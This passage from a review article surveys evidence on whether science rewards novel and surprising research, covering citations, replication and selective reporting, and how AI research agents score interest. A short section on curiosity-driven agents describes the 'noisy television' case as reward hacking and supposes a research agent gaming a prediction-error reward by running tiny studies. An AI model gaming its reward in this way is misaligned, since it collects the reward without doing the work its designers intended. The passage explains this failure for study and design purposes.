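None of the measures captures how surprising a result was. Foster and colleagues call rare choices "surprising" and connect them with unexpected findings, but their network records only which chemicals a paper mentions, not what the experiment found.

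### Whether the reward covers the risk

Foster and colleagues sorted the links in their network into five types. A "jump" brings in a chemical that nobody had studied before. The other four types link known chemicals. These links are "consolidations" if both chemicals belong to the same cluster of closely related chemicals and "bridges" if they belong to different clusters, and each kind can be new or a repeat of a known link. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps.

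These shares hardly changed even as the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most untried links are presumably not worth an experiment. Still, when Foster and colleagues modeled how scientists choose among the available links, the estimated preference for known links over new ones rose sharply over the period.

Papers that made rarer choices received more citations on average. In the three years after publication, papers that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. Citation counts also varied more among papers with rare types of link.

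The higher average makes risky projects worthwhile only if few enough of them fail. A project's expected citations are its chance of being published multiplied by the average citations for papers of its kind. To match a repeat's expected citations, a new-link project must be published at least 76% as often as a repeat, and a new-chemical project at least 65% as often. If nine in ten repeats are published, that means about 69% of new-link projects and 58% of new-chemical projects must be published. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that a scientist who wanted only citations should stick to repeats.

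That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about failure rates that MEDLINE data cannot confirm, because MEDLINE has no record of projects that led to no publication. In the example, new-link projects would be the better choice if 75% of them reached publication.

If Foster and colleagues are right about the odds, scientists take more risks than citations can justify. Foster and colleagues argue that people are gambling for extraordinary recognition. They collected 241,176 articles by the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, written in the 30 years before each prize. These articles had more new chemicals, and more new links within clusters, than ordinary articles did. The comparison cannot establish that taking risks wins prizes, and the researchers leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are luckier.

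Research agents do not work for prestige, and someone who runs many of them can spread the risk, so the average return matters more than the variation around it. In Foster and colleagues' view, the average return in citations is higher for repeats. The case for having agents explore therefore depends on new discoveries being worth more than their citations suggest.

### Recognition that comes late

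Wang and colleagues followed research articles published in 2001, in all fields, for 14 years. Only 11% cited a new pair of journals, meaning two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field, and compared these papers with papers that had no new pairs, controlling for field, number of references and team size.

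Highly novel papers received 12% more citations on average, with 15% more dispersion. Their odds of landing in the most-cited tenth rather than the middle 80% were about 17% higher, and so were their odds of landing in the least-cited tenth. These shifts are small in absolute terms. If ordinary papers divide 10%, 80% and 10% between the top, middle and bottom, highly novel ones would divide about 11.3%, 77.4% and 11.3%. The clearest gain was in the odds of reaching the top 1%, which were 40% higher, or roughly 1.4 papers in a hundred instead of 1.

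The timing of the citations may matter more than their spread. Over periods shorter than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and the gap kept growing. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 62% higher, but they had no significant advantage in their own field. The tissue-imaging paper did not reach the top 1% of its biology category until 2012, eight years after publication.

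Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with Impact Factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's Impact Factor is the average number of citations received by its papers from the previous two years. An editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject papers that won't be cited until their fifth year. A research agent that learned to judge ideas from early citations would probably pick up the same preference for work that is cited quickly.

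The method slightly favours novel papers. Wang and colleagues ignored any new pair of journals that nobody reused within three years, so some combinations that led nowhere did not count as novel. They report that the main results hold without this rule.

### Less risky once published

Carayol and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about risk from a far larger set of papers, 7.9 million articles from 1999 to 2011. The most novel tenth, judged by keywords, received 38% more citations over three years than the rest, or 32% more after adjusting for team size, location and other team features. Citations were also less dispersed among novel papers, by 15% before that adjustment. The citation advantage appeared without delay, and among the earliest papers in the set it was 42% one year after publication and 41% after ten.

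Part of the reason is that familiar topics are risky too, because other researchers may lose interest in them. Carayol and colleagues checked whether each paper's most unusual pair of keywords was still in use in the following two years. Novel pairs were more likely to still be in use than conventional ones. Papers that were both novel and on a subject that stayed active received 62% more citations than papers that were neither.

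Carayol and colleagues suggest that the risk in novel work comes before publication, which could explain why it has a reputation for risk despite being so well rewarded. Articles in the most prominent journals were six times as likely to be highly novel as articles in the least prominent, and the most prominent journals also reject the most papers. A database of published articles doesn't include failed submissions, so novel work can look safe there even if many novel projects are never published.

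An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of 100 conventional projects, 80 get published and receive 10 citations each. Of 100 novel projects, 50 get published and receive 14 each. The published novel papers get 40% more citations, but novel projects average only 7 citations per project started, compared with 8 for conventional ones. If referees are also stricter with unusual papers, they filter out the weak ones, and those that get published look more uniform as well as better. With the 38% citation advantage that Carayol and colleagues measured, novel projects would match conventional ones per project started if they were published 72% as often, which is close to Foster and colleagues' figure for new links.

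This explains how novelty can be risky for a researcher but safe for a published paper. It does not by itself explain why Wang and colleagues found more dispersion because, as Carayol and colleagues point out, they also studied only published papers. Carayol and colleagues attribute the result to Wang and colleagues' novelty measure, which counts journal pairs that are completely new. When they scored papers by rare journal pairs instead, they found neither extra dispersion nor delay.

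Selection could still contribute if referees filter the two kinds of novelty differently. Any referee can see that a paper is about wetlands and embeddings, but would rarely notice that it cites two journals that had never been cited together. Referees might then reject weak papers with unusual topics more often than weak papers with unusual references. This is a guess, and testing it would take records of rejected papers.

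The two studies' findings on journals differ less than they first seem to. Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers appeared in journals with higher Impact Factors on average, and they saw a disadvantage only when they compared similar papers. In the Bordeaux data, the most novel papers received about 10% more citations than the average paper in the same journal and year. Both studies indicate that novel papers end up in less prominent journals than their later citations would merit.

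### Judging proposals and newcomers

Grant applications include projects that may never happen, so they show some of what publication records leave out. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, the study measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of medical subject terms that had never appeared together in earlier literature. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

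Random assignment of evaluators rules out the possibility that the novel proposals happened to go to harsher evaluators, but those proposals may still have been worse, because novelty was not assigned at random.

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reviews several studies of real funders, which mostly found that risky or novel work was at a disadvantage. Applicants to the European Research Council with a record of risky research were less likely to win funding, even if they also had highly cited papers. A Swiss programme gave lower ratings to applicants with a record of novel work. In Japan, projects with competitive funding produced more novel work than projects with internal funding when the scientists were high-status, but less when they were low-status. Funders may be willing to back an unusual idea when they already trust the scientist proposing it.

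The penalty for unusual topics therefore seems to fall mostly before publication, which counts against the good outcome in Liu and colleagues' game.

A researcher can also take up a topic that is new only to them. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, measured how far scientists move from their own earlier work and found a "pivot penalty", meaning that a paper's impact falls as that distance grows. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of the research under its earlier title, praised the data but found the benefits of pivoting under-explored. The evaluator suggested that rewards might arrive later or that journals' preferences had changed, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

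*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that even applicants to doctoral programmes are less likely to be admitted if they are changing discipline. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, which suggests that much of it comes from evaluators' doubts. Those doubts had some basis, since among students who enrolled, those who had switched were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

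It is hard to know how much of this applies to research agents. A language model is trained on text from every discipline, so an agent should lose less than a person does by moving from chemistry to economics. It would still face the same doubts from evaluators if people decided which of its proposals to fund.

### Which kinds of novelty get cited

If science rewards surprising results more than unusual topics, papers with only new findings should do better than papers that also depart from existing theory or methods. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study used a language model to identify whether the introductions of 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles claimed novelty in theory, method or results. About 61% claimed new results only, and 37% claimed all three.

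Papers that claimed only new results received about 19% more citations over five years than papers claiming all three kinds of novelty, and their odds of being in the top 1% were 43% higher. This is weak evidence that science rewards results more readily than new approaches. A paper counted as having new results if its introduction announced a new finding, which nearly every research paper does, even when the finding is what everybody expected. The classification is also rough. The model scored 0.77 out of 1 for accuracy when the researchers checked 50 articles by hand, and it put 98% of the sample into two groups.

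Recognition can also depend on the kind of topic novelty. In *Triadic Novelty*, Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) studied research on philanthropy and non-profit organisations. Papers that connected distant topics received steady recognition, while papers that introduced a new topic received little unless others took it up. In Foster and colleagues' data, by contrast, papers with a new chemical had the highest average. A new chemical may be easier to recognise as a contribution than a new topic in the study of charities.

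All of these comparisons measure reward by citations, and a citation shows only that somebody mentioned a paper. People cite work to build on it, to dispute it, or because everyone else cites it. We therefore cannot tell from citation records whether novel papers replicate.

### Where AI has moved research so far

Hao and colleagues studied what happens to research topics when scientists use AI. They trained a language model to recognise AI methods in papers, and it identified 310,957 papers that used them among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner.

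As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's average position to its farthest paper. For AI papers, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter. A single outlier can change that distance, but the AI papers were also spread less evenly over topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people build on the same popular paper and sometimes duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

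The title of Hao and colleagues' paper claims that AI tools "contract science's focus", which is more than this comparison can support. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total, and a narrow group of papers can be added to a literature without narrowing the rest. They accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also come from the years when AI in science meant tools for classifying images or finding patterns in measurements, and people chose what to use them on.

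Their explanation for the narrowing probably applies to research agents too. The amount of AI research a topic attracted was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity or funding. Limits on available data probably also helped keep Fujimura's agent returning to its satellite data.

Data can also draw research towards neglected subjects. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Because the release was sudden, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between scientists who chose to use AI and those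 who did not. The result also suggests that collecting data on subjects that have little could widen what agents study without rewarding novelty. However, Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had moved towards the same proteins.

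## What replication studies show about surprising findings

Citation records don't show whether novel findings are true, but social scientists have now rerun enough studies to estimate roughly how many published findings replicate. It is harder to establish whether surprising findings replicate less often.

### The SCORE programme

The current benchmark is SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to test how well people and machines can judge the credibility of social and behavioural research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each design in advance. The samples were large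 enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

Researchers usually count a replication as successful if the new result is statistically significant and shows the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% if each paper counts once. Replications found no significant effect for about 40% of papers and a significant effect with an opposing pattern for about 10%.

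Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate depends heavily on the criterion used. The table gives four of the 13. They could not apply every criterion to every paper.

| What counts as success | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The old and new data, pooled, still show the effect | 74.8% |
| The new result is significant with the same pattern | 49.3% |
| The new estimate lies within the old one's margin of error | 38.6% |
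| The old estimate lies within the new one's margin of error | 28.6% |

Pooling is lenient because the original positive result counts towards its own confirmation. The last criterion is strict because the replications usually had bigger samples, and so smaller margins of error, and because a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect than the original did.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation in an outcome to about 1%. Some shrinkage was bound to happen, because the programme replicated only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to produce them. The sample was also not fully random, because researchers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but started work on only 198, partly based on funding and expertise.

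A replication success rate near one half is consistent with very different kinds of science. With a power of 0.8, the predictive value formula implies that half of a literature's findings are true if researchers honestly test hypotheses with a 1 in 17 chance of being right. The result is the same if the hypotheses have a 1 in 5 chance and selective reporting raises the false positive rate to 20%. Tyner and colleagues accept that nobody knows the best replication rate and that a field looking for discoveries should expect many false leads, but they object to overconfidence in published claims.

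### Forecasting which findings fail

If implausible findings fail to replicate more often, people should be able to predict some of the failures without running a study. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, tested this by asking 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge 27 well-known findings. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. So a layperson's sense of what is plausible gives some information about whether a finding will replicate, but not much.

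SCORE collected forecasts on a far larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) describes two methods covering 3,000 papers. In one, participants traded bets on whether findings would replicate. In the other, groups discussed each claim before giving a probability. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts. On those, both methods had a 76% chance of ranking a finding that replicated above one that did not, compared with 50% for guessing.

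The programme's AI systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems built to predict the experts' judgements. They imitated the spread of those judgements fairly well but could not separate findings that replicated from those that did not. The systems relied on methods such as simulated betting markets and knowledge graphs, so their failure is weak evidence about current language models. It is still a reason not to assume that an AI judge trained on expert ratings has learned to recognise the truth. AI agents trained to replicate papers avoid this problem by running the study.

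Other shortcuts for judging credibility look no better. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures across the programme and found that human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replication. The other credibility indicators it examined had a median correlation of 0.08 with measures of repeatability.

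Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used a simple formula to predict the outcomes of 70 older replications from each original study's p-value and the overall pattern of results in its field. The formula's average squared error was 0.216, against 0.220 for prediction markets in which academics had traded. The traders knew how surprising each finding was, yet they did no better than a formula that used no information about what the studies claimed. Successful human forecasts are therefore poor evidence that surprise makes findings fail to replicate, since forecasters may mostly be reacting to weak statistics.

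### Surprising results

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, tested surprise more directly, using 100 replications from a large psychology project whose participants had rated how surprising each original finding was. For each extra point of rated surprise, a finding had roughly half the odds of replicating (95% interval, about 29% to 89% of the odds).

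That interval excludes "no relationship", yet Dougherty and Horne call the evidence unclear because they also calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The hypotheses here were "surprise matters" and "surprise doesn't matter". The ratio was 1 to 1.58, very slightly in favour of no relationship, and they treat anything between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1 as uninformative. The two calculations can disagree because "surprise matters" is a vague hypothesis. Its probability is spread over many possible effect sizes, including some much larger than the one observed, which leaves less for sizes close to the observed one. A reader who expected a modest effect from the start would get a ratio more favourable to "surprise matters". The result is in the direction that low priors would predict, but 100 studies are too few to settle the question.

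Dougherty and Horne found no sign that journals compensate by demanding stronger evidence for surprising claims. Papers in journals with higher Impact Factors were rated slightly more surprising, but across 299,316 significant test results, the evidence in those journals was slightly weaker. The estimated probability that a reported effect was real fell from about 0.90 in the least prominent journals to 0.87 in the most prominent. This drop hardly matters for any one paper, but the probability should rise if editors were asking for stronger evidence.

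The prominent journals reported statistics more accurately. Dougherty and Horne used the output of a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper, and found that errors that changed whether a result was significant fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the least prominent journals to a little under 2 in the most prominent. Authors also reported 4.76% of non-significant results as significant, but only 0.32% of significant results as non-significant. Careless typing would not produce such a gap, so authors seem to check disappointing numbers more carefully than welcome ones.

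### Novel topics and the caliper test

Researchers can also tilt their results by choosing how to analyse their data, and SCORE measured how much that choice can change the conclusion. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. An author who tries several defensible analyses will therefore often get at least one disappointing result, which they can leave out of the paper.

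*Novelty and Selective Reporting in Economics* (Kadriu, 2026) examines whether researchers who write novel papers report results more selectively, since the priority rule gives them more to gain. It covers 43,140 statistical tests published in three leading economics journals between 2001 and 2010. It measures the novelty of each paper's topic from the paper's words and the journals it cites, and uses a caliper test to detect selective reporting.

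A caliper test compares how many results just pass a significance threshold with how many just miss it. At the 10% level, the threshold is a test statistic of 1.645. Without selection for significance, a result of 1.66 should be about as common as one of 1.63, because the threshold is only a convention. If published results pile up just above it, either authors have been searching for analyses that cross it or journals have been rejecting papers that fall short, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Kadriu uses regressions to test whether, among results near a threshold, those from novel papers are more likely to be significant.

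Kadriu found suggestive but weak evidence that they are, significant only at the 10% level and mainly for novelty measured from the text. In an earlier version, *Novelty & Reporting Bias in Economics* (2025), Kadriu found no association at any of the three usual thresholds, using 41,727 tests from the same journals and six measures of novelty. Six measures at three thresholds make 18 comparisons, so about one would pass a 5% test by luck if they were independent. The association was also absent in a sample of German dissertations and the articles that came out of them.

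Kadriu suggested in the earlier version that being novel "might already be enough". An economist with an unusual question may not need a striking answer to get published, and so has less reason to search for one. That would fit the idea that rewarding novel topics does less damage than rewarding surprising results. However, the caliper test misses authors who search hard enough to get well past the threshold, because their results don't pile up beside it.

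### Citations before and after a failure

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) reports that papers that fail to replicate receive more citations than those that replicate, as we would expect if science rewards surprise even when it is wrong. According to Times Higher Education, the analysis covered 80 replication studies, and the difference was 16 citations a year. For papers in *Nature* and *Science* it was 38 to 44 a year, but that comparison involves only eight failures and 13 successes. A summary in *Pandora's Box* (2021), a journal column, adds that the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings mentioned the failure.

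Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's suggested explanation is that reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting, according to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*. This is plausible, but it is a guess about reviewers based on what happened to papers years later. A paper can also attract citations for reasons unrelated to surprise, such as a fashionable subject.

The citation gap may not hold generally. Dougherty and Horne looked at 190 replications, mostly in psychology, of which 42% had succeeded. Citations did not predict success, which agrees with the evidence behind Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation, and the Bayes factor favoured no relationship by 13 to 1. The estimate leaned slightly towards more cited papers replicating more often. They used the logarithm of citations, which limits the influence of a few very famous papers. When raw counts are averaged in a small sample,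 a handful of famous papers that failed to replicate can produce a large gap.

Papers seem to lose some attention after they fail to replicate. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared yearly citations before and after the failure for each of 228 papers, adjusting for how citations normally rise and fall with a paper's age. Average predicted citations fell from 24.09 to 20.82 a year, a 14% decline, and the shortfall grew with time. Clark and colleagues caution that other criticism of the same work may have caused part of the decline.

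This finding is mostly compatible with Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, because it compares failed papers with their own past, while they compare failed papers with successful ones. A paper that starts 16 citations a year ahead and loses about three is still well ahead, and a study of 80 papers could easily miss a loss of that size. On either account, a research agent that searches for earlier work can still come across the failed paper, which stays in circulation and keeps most of its citations, many of them from papers that treat it as sound.

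### Support from independent teams

A new claim usually rests on one study by one team. In *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2018) measured whether and how much further support makes a claim more likely to replicate, and whether it matters who provides that support. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in humans. They then checked each drug-gene pair against data from a US government-funded programme that had used automated experiments to measure the effects of nearly 20,000 compounds. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

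For 89% of the claims, the support came from a single paper. Claims with low support replicated only 19% more often than chance, and those with very high support 45% more often. Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims on which both the literature and the experiments gave a clear direction, and examined who had done the supporting studies. Claims backed by the most independent sets of authors had about six times the odds of replicating as claims backed by the least independent sets. The difference between claims backed by the most and least varied methods was about as large. In a model that included all the factors, the amount of support for a claim and how far a few central scientists dominated the work on it accounted for most of the pattern.

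A widely supported claim was no more likely to replicate than one from a single paper when a few scientists dominated its support. Papers that shared an author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers with no author in common, so some of the agreement within a group evidently comes from the group rather than the biology.

These are correlations in one area of biomedicine, and they consider only the direction of an effect. The evidence on journal prestige is also mixed, because claims in more prominent journals were more likely to replicate here, whereas Dougherty and Horne's inconclusive estimate for psychology pointed the other way. But the result on independence is close to what the arithmetic of shared faults predicts, and it gives some empirical support to the doubts about research agents that confirm each other's findings.

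### Weak studies or a taste for surprise

Vu and Faridani argue that small samples and small true effects contribute more to failed replications than selective reporting, which researchers usually blame. They cite a 2016 survey in which 90% of researchers named selective reporting as a contributor.

If a published finding has a p-value of 0.05, the estimated chance that a rerun of the same size will be significant in the same direction is about 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology, and 10% for social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. Even at a p-value of 0.01, the chances are only 40%, 37% and 23%. A result that barely reaches significance has usually had some luck, which is unlikely to recur in the rerun.

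The chance that a published finding with a given p-value will replicate does not depend on how strongly journals prefer significant results. Suppose that 100 studies end with a p-value of 0.04 and that 30 of them would replicate. One journal publishes all 100, and another publishes 50. If the second journal looks only at the p-value, it can't tell which studies would replicate, so about 15 of its 50 will, which is the same 30% rate as in the first journal. Publication bias still does harm by hiding null results.

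The argument holds only if publication depends on the p-value alone, which isn't true of a journal that also favors surprising findings. If such a journal picks the 50 least expected of the 100 findings, and those are more often false, fewer than 15 will replicate. Vu and Faridani's result therefore removes much of the blame for low replication rates from the preference for significant findings, but a preference for surprising ones could still lower those rates.

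Their figures can be read that way. They call an effect "near-null" if a rerun of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. Among findings with a p-value of 0.05, they estimate that 16% are near-null in experimental economics and 76% in the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. Both journals clearly favor unexpected findings, and a low prior probability would produce this pattern. But so would small samples, because whether an effect counts as near-null depends on how precisely the study measured it. The estimate for the two journals also comes from only 21 studies.

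The evidence for sample size is stronger. Across the seven bodies of research that Vu and Faridani examined, the chance of replication at a p-value of 0.05 rose steadily with the median sample size. Within economics, studies that use instrumental variables, a way of estimating cause and effect without an experiment, show more signs of selective reporting than randomised trials do, but their just-significant findings are more likely to replicate because their samples are much larger. The model leaves out researchers who rework one dataset until it gives the result they want, so it probably understates the effect of selective reporting in the worst cases.

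Rewarding surprise very probably makes a literature less reliable, as the predictive value formula implies. Its contribution to the observed failure rate is unknown and may well be smaller than that of small samples. The evidence that findings on unusual topics are less reliable is much weaker, and consists of little more than Kadriu's result, which is significant at the 10% level.

None of these studies experimentally changed what researchers were rewarded for. A proper test would randomly assign researchers to be rewarded for either surprise or accuracy, then replicate the work of both groups. Nobody is likely to run this test on people because their careers would be at stake, but with research agents, an experimenter could set the incentive with a single sentence in the prompt.

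## How interest is defined in research agents

A prompt that asks for "surprising" research does not define the word, so its meaning depends on the language model. Some developers instead define interest as a number, so that an agent can score its options and pursue the best. Many of these scores come from older work on robots and game-playing programs, which needed a way to choose what to try when they had no goal or a misleading one. Some scores measure how novel a topic is, while others measure how surprising a result is and have the same reliability problems as surprise.

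### Distance from earlier attempts

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley designed novelty search for problems in which aiming at the goal leads the wrong way. Mazes are the standard example. As *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) explains, a program that scores robots by their straight-line distance from the exit can end up favouring those that get stuck in a dead end beside it. Novelty search ignores the exit and favours robots that finish where few others have. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the score as an average:

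novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Each d is the distance to one of the k most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. If the three nearest robots finished 2, 3 and 4 metres away, the score is the average, 3. This works well in a maze because a robot can reach only a limited number of places, and one of them is the exit.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and research is such a domain. It also reports that the hardest part is describing behaviours so that a program can compare them. A robot's final position is an obvious description, but a hypothesis has no obvious equivalent, so the usual substitute is a numerical summary of its text. By that measure, an implausible theory, such as one that links hurricane damage to the number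 of vowels in the storm's name, may score as very novel.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for its prediction errors. The program then seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict, where there is presumably something to learn. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes agents that learned to play many Atari games with this reward alone.

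The weakness is that some things are unpredictable because they are random. An agent watching a television that shows random images keeps making large prediction errors, even with a perfect model of televisions, so it has no reason to look away. The 2018 study tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching such a screen as reward hacking, or collecting a reward without doing what its designer wanted. One later fix rewards the agent for unfamiliar sights instead of wrong forecasts. A television with a few preset images then eventually earns the agent little reward, but one with an endless supply of new images could still keep it watching.

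*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested Schmidhuber's original rule on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells showed predictable images, and the other half showed new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent using the rule had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. The best possible error on pure noise was 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about the predictable cells. An agent that moved at random reduced its error to 2.35.

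A research agent rewarded for prediction error could get stuck on small datasets, much as a curiosity-driven agent can get stuck watching a television that shows random noise. Estimates from 20 participants vary so much that nobody can forecast them well, so the agent would keep running studies of that size.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself:

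reward = error before − error after

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reducing its error. Its error stays at 0.50 on random static and at 0.02 on a problem it has mastered, but falls from 0.50 to 0.40 on a third problem. Only the third problem produces a reward, so the agent works on problems that are hard but learnable.

Improvement is hard to measure because the difference between two noisy errors is noisier than either. On the grid, Schmidhuber's later rule reduced the error to 2.94, which was far better than his original rule but still worse than moving at random. Random steps do well in a world that small because they reach each cell about 39 times on average. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes a similar result for WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment and revises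 them. Plain prediction error worked better there because learning progress was hard to estimate. It would be even harder to estimate for a research agent that runs each experiment once.

It is also unclear what is supposed to improve, since a language model's weights do not change while an agent works. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most current agents therefore explore "stochastically", by drawing varied outputs from a fixed model. An agent studying a new material might generate ten hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent, in their sense, would predict the result of each possible experiment under every hypothesis, then run the experiment that best distinguished between the hypotheses. They concede that a model's predictions can improve as results accumulate in its context, but this improvement rarely determines what the agent does next. Some methods with "curiosity"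 in their names reward a model for unusual wording in its own answers, which need not involve learning about the world.

### Asking a model what people find interesting

Lehman and Stanley returned to the problem in 2023 with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune. Their system, OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness), uses a language model to estimate what people would find interesting. This handles pointless topics such as the vowels in hurricane names, because a model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people consider pointless. The AI Scientist uses a simple version of the same approach when it rates its own ideas, and other developers train reward models on scientists' ratings.

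Such a score favours what people already like to read about, and it is no more precise than the word "interesting". Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoDiscovery* that scientists disagree too much about the merits of research for an automated imitation of their taste to be reliable. They built their own research agent around a precisely defined quantity.

### Bayesian surprise in AutoDiscovery

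Bayesian surprise is the amount by which evidence changes an observer's beliefs. A television showing random images produces none once the viewer knows they are random, because no image changes their beliefs. In AutoDiscovery, the observer is a language model.

The system receives a dataset and a budget of 500 hypotheses, but no research question. A group of language-model agents plans an experiment, states a hypothesis about its outcome, writes the code and reviews the result. In an illustration that Agarwal and colleagues take from data on hurricanes, the hypothesis is that the femininity of a storm's name predicts the property damage. Before the experiment, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. Afterwards it asks another 30 times, with the results in the prompt. It then combines the answers:

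belief before = (1 + t₁) / 32

belief after = (1 + t₁ + t₂) / 62

Here t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after the experiment. The extra 1 in each numerator and 2 in each denominator set belief at 0.5 before any answers are counted. The system can calculate how far apart the two states of belief are, but the search only gives a hypothesis 1 if belief reaches or crosses 0.5 from either side, and 0 otherwise.

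Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the experiment and 24 times out of 30 after it. The share of "true" answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the computed belief rises only from 7/32, or 0.22, to 31/62, or exactly 0.5, which is just enough to count. With 23 "true" answers after the experiment, the belief would be 0.48 and the hypothesis would earn no reward. In February 2026 the developers replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the size of the shift, and replaced the true-or-false question with a five-point scale. A later version of the rule counts any shift of at least 0.3, so a move from 0.2 to 0.8 easily qualifies, and a move from 0.6 to 0.95 also qualifies even though the model already believed the hypothesis before the experiment.

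Each hypothesis becomes a branch in a tree, and the model proposes follow-ups after reading the experiments that led to it. To choose where to work next, the system scores the branches:

score = surprises / visits + C × √(2 ln(parent's visits) / visits)

The surprises and visits are totals for the whole branch. The left-hand term raises the scores of branches that have produced surprises, the right-hand term raises the scores of branches with few visits, and C sets the balance between them. Suppose one branch has four surprises in ten visits, another has none in two, and their parent has 12 visits. If C is 1, the branches score 1.10 and 1.58, so the second is explored next. Unlike Pro² Agent's rule, which spread effort by counting attempts, this one also takes into account how the attempts turned out.

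Agarwal and colleagues compared the tree search with four simpler methods on 21 datasets, mostly from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. One method drew hypotheses independently, another followed a single chain, a third always extended the best branch, and the fourth kept the best eight candidates at each level. All the methods had the same reward and budget. The tree search found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that surprised the model, and it did best on 17 datasets. When o4-mini, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o, the tree search no longer beat the method that always extended the best branch.

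People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject judged 1,620 hypotheses from searches that used four different rewards. For three of these rewards, the system asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interest (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
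| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
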